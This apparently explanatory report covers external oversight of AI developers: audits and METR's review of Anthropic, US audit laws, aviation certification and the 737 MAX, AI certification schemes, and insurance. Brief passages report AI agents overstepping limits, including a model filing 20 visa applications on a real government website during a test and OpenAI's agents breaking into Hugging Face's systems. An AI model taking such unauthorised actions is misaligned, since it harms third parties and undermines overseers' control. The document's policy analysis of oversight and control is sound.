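*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the public version of the August report also understated the acceleration. In that version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative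 than "less than two".

The public wording may have been literally true, and METR did not find that Anthropic had invented anything. The finding is still good evidence that outside audits are useful, because no reader of the public report could have discovered the difference. METR's work resembles a level 2 audit in length and access, but it concentrated on one subject, so it is not a level 2 audit of the company.

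### Laws, bills and the White House accord

Anthropic voluntarily invited METR to review it. In Illinois, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in 2026, requires frontier developers to get an independent audit every year. According to the Transparency Coalition, the law also covers the auditors' access and the publication of results.

California has started by regulating auditors, with two 2026 laws that the governor's office describes as the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards and procedures, and AB 1405 creates a state registry and bans unregistered firms from selling AI audits. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. The registry need not be fully running until January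 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators could take up in early 2027.

In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of the largest companies' models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed parts of the bill in September. It was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement of this kind. A rival proposal, the Great American AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would create a federal framework and override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. If Congress passed it as written, it might invalidate state audit requirements before some of them had taken full effect.

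The White House has chosen a voluntary agreement. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord without deadlines in September and accepted some deadlines in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January. Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the first finding came much later.

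California legislators proposed a much stronger measure on 7 December. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would have the state assign evaluators to large frontier developers. The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz's commentary on the bill, *RTFB* (2026), explains that the evaluators would work inside the companies and that the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to report monthly how they divide their computing power between safety, research and customers. Independent checks of those reports would resemble the chip-hour accounting in the level 4 example.

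### Who chooses and pays the auditor

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses or inspects the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company accounts since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | State boards and the PCAOB |
| New York City's hiring audits | The employer or the software vendor | Whoever hires the auditor | Nobody |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody |
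| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Nobody |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better when it announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from a source other than the audited company at levels 3 and 4. At lower levels, they would accept payment from the audited company if auditors disclose it. At level 2, auditors would also need enough other income.

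An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that these arrangements matter. Factories there hire and pay the firms that audit their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this for a random selection of factories, and published the results in 2013. The regulator assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

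The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of payment alone is unclear. AI audits are also harder to check than chimney measurements, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The result still strongly supports having someone other than the developer choose the auditor. AB 1 would do this, while the White House accord leaves the choice to the companies.

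### Cost and scarce experts

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. By comparison, Enron paid $25 million for its audit in 2000. Frontier developers spend billions on computing, so they can afford an audit at any level. The price would matter more to a small company whose model barely exceeds a legal threshold, which is a reason to adjust the required level to the risk.

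Qualified auditors are harder to find than funding. Six companies want auditors by the end of December, and Illinois will require annual audits. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks and covered a single subject. If laws require audits faster than the profession can train auditors, companies may end up with checklists like those that Killoran and Park feared. Brundage and colleagues want accreditation and teams that combine several firms' skills, but neither can quickly supply many experienced auditors.

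### Secrecy and the limits of verification

Anthropic's defense of its redactions is reasonable, because publishing its research methods could help competitors build dangerous systems sooner. Financial auditors also keep their working papers private. But investors can read the accounts, and auditors follow detailed public standards that limit how far two audit firms can disagree. AI has no comparable standards for judging whether a system could escape human control.

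In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might seize control. Researchers can't develop those methods if they can't see the evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) similarly warns that reliable tests are hard to build and that experts disagree about the main risks.

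Cotra's objection is strong when an auditor declares a model safe, but weaker when the auditor checks facts, such as whether a company followed its release procedure, how it used its chips, or whether its public report matches its private one. METR checked the last of these without a settled science of AI risk. Auditors could start with such facts and label their judgments about danger as judgments.

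Someone outside the company and its auditor still needs to see the redacted evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls on Congress to subpoena it. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would give an oversight body the full report and let it inspect the audit. That would protect trade secrets from competitors without relying only on one auditor's word.

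### Can auditors inside a company stay independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

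METR's record is the best evidence against the charge of bias. METR criticized Anthropic's February report in May, and in November it said that the August report had understated the acceleration. An auditor that wanted to please the company would not have made these criticisms. But the objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic can end the arrangement, and METR can publish a warning but can't stop a model.

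Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners inside large banks, who have legal powers and are more numerous. About 65 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan in 2012, when the bank lost about $6 billion on trades made in London. A Senate investigation found that the bank had given its regulator incomplete and misleading information. Evaluators assigned by the state under AB 1 would be harder to dismiss than METR, and officials could act on their findings, but a company could still mislead the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would not expect audits below level 3 to catch most deliberate concealment, and no developer has yet reached that level.

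## Certification and technical standards

An audit report describes what the auditors found and leaves readers to decide whether it is good enough. In certification, a recognized body makes that judgment for them by stating that the product or organization meets a published standard. Aviation's certification system is one of the most demanding, but it failed notoriously with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### How a new aircraft type gets approved

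Before an American airline can carry passengers in a new type of airliner, the FAA must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases:

1. **Application.** The maker briefs the FAA on the aircraft, and the FAA makes a first assessment of the risks.
2. **Rules.** The FAA lists the rules that this design must meet. It can grant exemptions, and it writes special conditions for features that the rules did not anticipate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* gives the example of electric aircraft that take off vertically.
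3. **Plan.** For each rule, the maker proposes a test, analysis, inspection or simulation to show compliance. The FAA decides whether the method is sound.
4. **Factory.** The FAA audits the maker's facilities and quality controls.
5. **Tests.** The maker submits engineering data and safety assessments. The FAA checks that the prototypes match the design, then authorizes and oversees flight tests.
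6. **Type certificate.** The FAA confirms that the design meets every rule on the list.
7. **Production certificate.** A second certificate lets the maker mass-produce the approved design.

Flight tests can't establish the most important requirement. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many, so engineers calculate the risk instead. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If a disaster requires two such sensors to fail independently in the same hour, the probability is

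*10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour*

which is low enough. One sensor alone is 10,000 times too unreliable. But the limit is only 10⁻⁵ for failures that engineers classify as "major" instead of "catastrophic", and one sensor can meet that. The evidence a maker must provide therefore depends on how severe it thinks a failure would be, which often depends on how it expects pilots to react.

A major design change needs its own approval, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. The manufacturer can apply to amend the original certificate, and many unchanged parts can then stay under older rules. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the 737's twelfth derivative.

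### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus. Its larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces what happened next:

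- **2012:** In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activates by mistake, and calls the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.
- **June 2013:** Boeing employees plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean "a greater certification and training impact".
- **2015:** A Boeing employee who does approval work for the FAA asks whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. Boeing keeps the design.
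- **March 2016:** Two senior managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agrees to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agree don't know about the redesign.
- **March 2017:** The FAA certifies the aircraft.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. The captain's maintenance report did not mention this. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which killed 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

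Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly counter it, and this classification made a single sensor acceptable. Boeing's engineers had concluded that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic, and a test pilot had been that slow. If the safety assessment had used that result, the aircraft would have needed a different design.

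Shneiderman attributes the gap in the manual to designers who believed their system could not fail. The 2013 minutes suggest that Boeing also wanted to avoid the cost of more training and scrutiny. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report to support changes in the law, so its judgments of motive deserve some caution, but the report quotes Boeing's own documents.

People draw opposite conclusions from the 737 MAX crashes. Maryland Today's *UMD Human-Computer Interaction Expert Says Faulty Machine Learning Algorithms Risk Safety* summarizes an essay in which Shneiderman uses the crashes to argue for national oversight of algorithms. A skeptic can reply that the MAX had just been through some of the strictest oversight in any industry. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed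 the established process, but that the FAA had still badly misunderstood MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thinks that two crashes of a compliant aircraft prove the system was flawed.

The fix to the 737 MAX suggests that better certification could have prevented the crashes. In November 2020 the FAA let the plane fly again with software that compares readings from both sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event. These changes required no new technology. To catch the problem during the original certification, the FAA needed to know what MCAS could do and to question Boeing's assumption about pilots.

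### When the maker's staff do the approving

The FAA delegates much of its approval work to manufacturers' employees, who know the designs best. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of the respondents in this role said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee documented four instances in which such employees failed to represent the FAA's interests, though it concedes not all of them broke a rule.

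Congress changed the aircraft certification system in December 2020. The table draws on the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* and Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*. The last column applies each change to AI.

| Weakness | Change in aviation | Equivalent for an AI developer |
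|---|---|---|
| Boeing chose the employees who acted for the FAA | The FAA approves or rejects each one | A regulator approves the employees who sign test results |
| Managers put pressure on them | Interference is illegal, and supervisors risk fines | Penalties for pressing a tester to sign |
| Concerns stayed inside Boeing | These employees can speak to FAA officials at any time | Testers can go straight to the regulator |
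| Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system | Makers list all new systems and planned changes at the start | Developers list new abilities, tools and permissions |
| FAA offices each saw part of the picture | Independent experts review the project as a whole | Reviewers examine the model together with its tools and safeguards |

It is too early to say how well these reforms work. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General doubted, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, that the FAA could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing, but the law was then only two months old. The door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024 because the factory had left out four bolts, a production failure that even a perfect design review would have missed.

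An AI regulator would probably have to delegate too, since few people outside the developers can run the most demanding tests. The MAX case suggests that delegation is tolerable only if bad news reaches a regulator with enough expertise to recognize it.

### What certification exists for AI

No AI system goes through anything like type certification. The best-known AI certificate applies to organizations and is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard requires a company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. An outside body checks that the company does this and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with yearly visits. The standard does not set a maximum error rate or require the certifier to test a model.

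Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. In 2026, one of its models filed 20 visa applications on a real government website during a test. The certificate covers how Anthropic manages AI, so the incident doesn't show that the certifier made a mistake. But a customer would have been wrong to read the certificate as a statement about the models' behavior.

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk system goes on the market. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. An outside body must take part in some cases, such as many medical devices and certain biometric systems. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems.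 This is more complete delegation than Boeing's, because no authority has to approve the system or the employees who assess it before the sale.

These duties have not yet begun. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. General-purpose models have separate duties and need no conformity assessment, so the Act does not require certification of the models that frontier developers train.

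Some marks are meant for products. IEEE CertifAIEd, from the engineers' association IEEE, covers transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. The Digital Trust Label, from Switzerland, is for digital services and aims to be readable by consumers. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, rated ten governance instruments, including these four:

| Instrument | Assurance | Real-world impact | Signal to the market |
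|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Strong | None | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Strong | Partial | Strong |

None of the ten was rated "strong" for real-world impact. The ratings are the group's own judgments, based on published documents, and a "strong" rating for assurance seems generous for the AI Act because most providers will assess themselves.

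### Certifying a process or an outcome

Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal process, from trustworthy AI, which concerns results that outsiders can verify. Suppose a hospital buys software that decides which emergency patients to see first. An assessor certifying the process checks that the developer analyzed the risks, tested the software and trained the staff, while an assessor certifying the results checks whether the sickest patients now see a doctor sooner.

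A process certificate can be accurate even when the product is dangerous. The French company PIP made breast implants under a quality system that a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved for the European market. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the certifier's announced visits. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP's implants.

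Outcome certificates have the opposite weakness. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first fatal crash, so an assessor who looked only at outcomes in September 2018 would have found no fatal crashes. Outcomes are good evidence about frequent harms, such as wrong diagnoses or unfair rejections, because a few months of use produce enough cases to measure them. For rare disasters, an assessor has to examine the design and the assumptions behind it, as the FAA should have done with MCAS.

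### Certificates as a signal to buyers

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent certification based on outcomes, mainly because they think the market doesn't reward safety. They draw on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay extra for the good ones, so the owners of good cars have little reason to sell. Similarly, an AI company that pays for careful testing can't charge more for it if a careless rival makes the same claims. Publishing its test results may hurt the careful company, because competitors and plaintiffs can use any weakness it admits.

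A 2026 survey put questions about responsible AI to 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% thought that companies which handle AI more responsibly would probably do better financially, but only 14% considered themselves good at assessing the risks. A trusted certificate could help investors assess them. One proposed certificate has several tiers, like the LEED certificates for green buildings, and each tier requires more evidence of benefit than the last. Its model for adoption is SOC 2, a voluntary data-security standard that became almost compulsory once large customers demanded it. Connecticut is already experimenting with outside verification under a pilot program that its governor signed into law in June 2026.

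Certification works only if careless companies find the certificate harder to get. Suppose it brings in £200,000 of extra business. A careful company spends £50,000 on the assessment and passes. A careless one would have to spend £300,000 on repairs first, so it doesn't apply, and buyers can rely on the certificate. But if the assessor only reads policy documents, the careless company can hire a consultant to write them for £60,000 and pass. It may even want the certificate more, because a company with a good reputation already has its customers' trust.

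Certification schemes with weak checks can attract less trustworthy applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites displaying a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which did little to verify applicants, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual reviews. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found a similar pattern in the American chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental program, which had no outside checks or penalties in the 1990s. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and members did not improve faster than non-members.

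Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognize part of the danger, and ask for assessors without ties to the AI industry and regular checks that different assessors reach the same conclusions. But the lowest tier in their proposal would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already produce, such as test results and incident records. This keeps costs down for careful companies, but also for careless ones unless the assessor verifies the evidence. Most buyers may check only whether a product has a certificate, so the lowest tier would need the strictest safeguards against certifying weak applicants.

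The group also admits that buyers may care more about price and convenience. Customers can make a certificate spread, as they did with SOC 2, but its popularity is not evidence that certified companies lose less data.

### Industry standards and maturity models

Certification requires a standard, and Shneiderman's tenth recommendation is that companies help write standards and then follow them. Shared standards let buyers compare products on the same test. But the experts who write them often work for the companies that must comply, and few of the people affected can spend years on committees. This imbalance matters most in the EU, where the law presumes that a company following an official European standard meets the legal requirements covered by that standard.

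A maturity model rates how well an organization works instead of passing or failing it. Most follow one that Carnegie Mellon University developed for software suppliers to the US military in the late 1980s. The five-stage model by Winby and Xu applies the idea to human-centered AI:

| Level | What the organization does | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Makes isolated efforts, mostly without users' input | Share of people trained |
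| 2. Developing | Interviews some users and runs basic usability tests | Differences in outcomes between groups |
| 3. Defined | Has standard processes for design and ethical review | Users' success at set tasks |
| 4. Managed | Measures its practices and acts on the figures | Scores from ethics audits |
| 5. Optimizing | Keeps improving, with users involved in design | Number of product changes prompted by feedback |

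An organization finds its level by comparing itself with the criteria for each stage, using surveys, interviews and these metrics. The model has no formula for combining them and no pass marks, so two assessors could place the same company at different levels. Some of the metrics measure the wrong thing. Levels 1 to 4 each include a metric for progress through the model's own design program. A company could do well on the level 5 metric in the table by releasing bad products and changing them often. Winby and Xu acknowledge that the field lacks standardized measurement tools.

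The original software model has better support. In a study of 30 products from one company, published in 2000, Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter found that more mature processes were associated with fewer defects. However, the study measured defects rather than accidents, and software can contribute to an accident while mostly doing what its designers intended, as MCAS did. The human-centered AI model lacks even this kind of support, so it is better suited to planning improvements inside a company than to reassuring a regulator.

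### Certifying a model that keeps changing

An aircraft design may stay much the same for years, whereas a developer may update an AI model every few weeks. If an assessment takes ten weeks and the updates come every four, the developer will have replaced the tested version twice before the certificate arrives. Even if each update has only a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one in a year of 13 updates is

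*1 − 0.98¹³ ≈ 23%*

A certificate for the company's process would remain valid after model updates, but it provides little information about any one version. Certifying a single version provides more, but the certificate soon applies to a model that nobody uses.

Since 2022, American law has let the maker of a medical device get advance approval for a plan of future changes. The plan states what the maker may change, how it will test each change and what results are acceptable. Any change outside the plan needs a new review. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they are sold. Advance approval works well for a program that looks for tumors in scans, because its task stays the same. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose next version may do things that nobody listed in the plan.

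Aviation's distinction between major and minor changes is also hard to apply to AI. The FAA now treats a change as major if it appreciably affects a characteristic relevant to safety. Engineers can often predict whether a change to a wing will do this, but a small amount of extra training can alter a language model's behavior in unrelated tasks. A developer would have to test every update before deciding whether it was minor, and MCAS shows why the developer's own description of a change isn't enough.

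An AI certificate's validity should depend mainly on what has changed since the assessment, rather than on an expiry date. Aircraft certification offers some support for this. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered a study of whether the FAA should keep approving new versions of old designs. Broderick's *Mitre Urges More Safety Focus In Derivative Evaluations* reports that the research organization MITRE advised keeping the practice but applying newer safety-critical rules to those versions. Aviation Week's *FAA's Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds* adds that MITRE saw "no clear safety benefit" in a time limit on such approvals. An AI certificate could name the version, the tools the model may use and the uses the assessor examined, and lapse when the developer gives the model a new tool, removes a safeguard or finds a dangerous new ability.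 Buyers would also need a public register showing whether the certificate still covers the version they are using.

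## Insurers, campaign groups and professional bodies

An insurer that covers a bad product has to pay for the damage, while a certifier that approves one may lose some of its reputation. Shneiderman therefore counts insurers as allies. In 2017 he told Science Friday that they "will push for safer conditions", as they have for buildings. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue take a similar view in a paper condensed by the Cato Institute, arguing that government regulators earn no more when they regulate well and on average have no better information than anyone else.

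### How fire insurers came to oversee buildings

A fire insurer can refuse to cover a warehouse unless the owner installs sprinklers, charge less for a brick building than a wooden one, send an inspector, and reject a claim if the owner had turned the sprinklers off. Banks seldom lend on an uninsured building, so the owner can't easily ignore the insurer.

When electricity brought new fire hazards, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to write standards and test products. Manufacturers were not legally required to comply, but insurers and retailers began to look for the UL mark, and building codes later required certified products such as sprinklers.

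In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend the same approach for AI agents. Their main example of its success is a device that cuts the power when wiring starts to spark. UL published a standard for it in 1996, and the national electrical code adopted it in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failures fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Other improvements probably contributed to the fall, since many older houses lack the device.

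### A building code for software

Carl Landwehr, a computer security researcher, proposed a building code for software in *We Need a Building Code For Building Code*. He compares security staff to firefighters in a city whose builders keep putting up firetraps. His example is Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that went unnoticed for more than two years. It arose because the programmers failed to check the size of a block of memory.

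Landwehr wants experts and software companies to agree on the code themselves, perhaps with insurers' endorsement, because builders and architects wrote building codes before governments adopted them. He wants inspections to be simple, because there would soon be too few expert reviewers if the code required them. Software can already detect many common flaws. He does not expect the code to stop a determined, well-funded attacker. He later held workshops to draft codes for medical devices and power systems.

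An inspector can't check a trained model this way, but can check the ordinary software around it. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: read untrusted text, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes. The furniture company's agent broke this rule because it read emails, had access to the company's accounts and paid suppliers. An inspector could have seen this from its permissions alone.

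### When a discount makes a control worth buying

Suppose that company has a 5% chance each year of losing £200,000 to fraudulent invoices. It could require staff to phone suppliers before the agent pays a new account, which would cost £6,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%. The insurer expects to spend 80% of its premiums on claims, so it charges

*premium = probability × loss / 0.8*

| | Without phone checks | With phone checks |
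|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | £10,000 | £2,000 |
| Premium | £12,500 | £2,500 |
| Cost of the checks | £0 | £6,000 |
| Total cost to the company | £12,500 | £8,500 |

The checks cost £6,000, so the company would buy them for the £10,000 discount, or for any discount above £6,000, which is 48% of the original premium. But Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers typically offer at most 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers about 40%. A 25% discount would be £3,125, so the insured company would skip the checks. Without insurance it would have bought them, because they prevent £8,000 of expected losses.

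People take less care when someone else bears the loss, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurers can reduce it by making customers pay part of each loss. If the company had to bear the first £150,000 of each loss, the checks would save it £6,000 a year in expected losses before any discount, but it would have little insurance left.

### Rare, very large and shared losses

An insurer with 1,000 such customers expects 50 claims a year, costing £10 million. If the frauds are unrelated, it will have between about 36 and 64 claims in 95% of years, and its £12.5 million in premiums will usually be enough. If instead all the customers use the same AI model, and a flaw in it hits every one of them once in 20 years, the average yearly cost is still £10 million, but in the year the flaw hits, the insurer owes £200 million.

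This kind of shared failure is plausible because, according to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply over 80% of the models that businesses rent. They suggest that, for now, insurers should exclude losses caused by the underlying model. That would protect insurers but leave customers without cover for the part of the system they can't inspect or repair.

Rare disasters are hard to price because an insurer may see no claims for decades whether the true chance is 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in 100,000. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that nuclear insurers still managed to price such risks with very little data. In the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. But reactors change far more slowly than AI models, so the insurers' knowledge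 stayed useful for longer.

Very large losses also weaken the incentive to buy cover. A developer worth $500 billion that causes $2 trillion of damage can pay at most a quarter of it, and has little reason to insure the rest. Trout wants frontier developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers, so that each company would have a financial reason to check on the others. He expects large companies will otherwise insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would provide no independent check. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), he recommends that the law require insurance against catastrophes and forbid the use of such subsidiaries to provide it. However, a mutual with few members would spread the risk poorly, and its members could agree on lenient rules.

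### Do insurers reduce risk or only transfer it?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will make AI much safer, because they think insurers largely failed to improve cybersecurity. Victims often did not disclose cyberattacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed how customers had set up their safeguards, and thorough inspections risked driving customers to competitors. Premiums therefore depended mostly on revenue and industry, which gave companies little reward for better security. Some insurers also supplied lawyers who kept the causes of an incident out of written records, which reduced the risk of a lawsuit but not of another attack.

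Trout, who works for the AI insurance startup AIUC, accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require specific controls. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, standard practice. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses rose about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But businesses that buy insurance may already have been more careful.

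The evidence from underground fuel tanks is better. Michigan had a public fund that paid to clean up leaks. When the state closed it in the 1990s, tank owners turned to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%. Their study compared two kinds of cover, so it supports pricing by risk but doesn't show that insurance is safer than no insurance. In a 2004 study of American drivers, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that wider insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths.

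Insurers seem most likely to reduce risk when they can observe and reward precautions. They can easily check a tank's age and construction or an AI agent's permissions, but it is much harder to assess whether a frontier model would misbehave in an untested situation.

### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Most insurance cover for AI failures has been unintended, because older policies never mentioned AI and so might cover an AI error that led to an ordinary claim. Insurers are now removing this cover. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published forms that exclude generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the broadest form, which removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise from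 generative AI.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings of such exclusions by 31 July 2026, and that 2,369 were in force. The count comes from an insurance seller. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, so the count does not show how many policies contain one. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were still spreading and that most customers had not checked their policies.

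Specialist cover is growing too. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and newer policies cover invented answers, data leaks and copyright claims. In September 2026 the insurer CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy, following Beazley (McGee 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Coverage limits reach about $50 million, which Trout and colleagues think is ten to a hundred times too low for the largest business uses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It relies on insurers' public descriptions, so the contracts may cover less than the comparison suggests.

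AIUC comes closest to the UL model. Its standard for agents, AIUC-1, requires companies to pass performance tests every quarter. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Lovable, whose agents build software, became the first coding platform to earn the certificate, which comes with insurance from the Lloyd's market. AIUC-1 works if certified agents cause fewer claims than similar uncertified agents, but the market is too young to tell.

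### "Hold harmless" contracts

Liability insurance is useful only to companies that someone can sue. "Hold harmless" clauses, which Shneiderman wants to end, protect many software developers from lawsuits by their customers. He told Science Friday that these clauses belong to the "adolescence" of software engineering.

Suppose a builder uses an AI tool that miscalculates the load on a balcony, and the balcony collapses. The injured people sue the builder. The builder's insurer may refuse to pay because of an AI exclusion, and the software contract may prevent the builder from recovering the money from the developer. In that case, the builder bears the whole loss without being able to fix the tool. The developer, who could fix it, faces no claim from the builder and so has less need for an insurer that would inspect the product.

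*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that manufacturers of physical products used similar disclaimers until courts rejected them. A contract also can't bind people who never signed it. Hugging Face did not have to accept OpenAI's customer terms before OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, so a "hold harmless" clause would be a poor defense in that case.

Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's advisers on frontier AI that insurance probably won't work without liability. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but a separate EU directive treats software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The software's maker will not be able to use a contract to escape liability to people injured by a defect. The directive does not cover a business's purely financial losses, so companies will still have to negotiate over those.

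### Campaigners and face recognition

Campaign groups can put pressure on a company without a contract or a lawsuit. Shneiderman's main example is the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. *Gender Shades*, her 2018 study with Timnit Gebru, tested gender-guessing software on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The error rate never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and was far higher for darker-skinned women.

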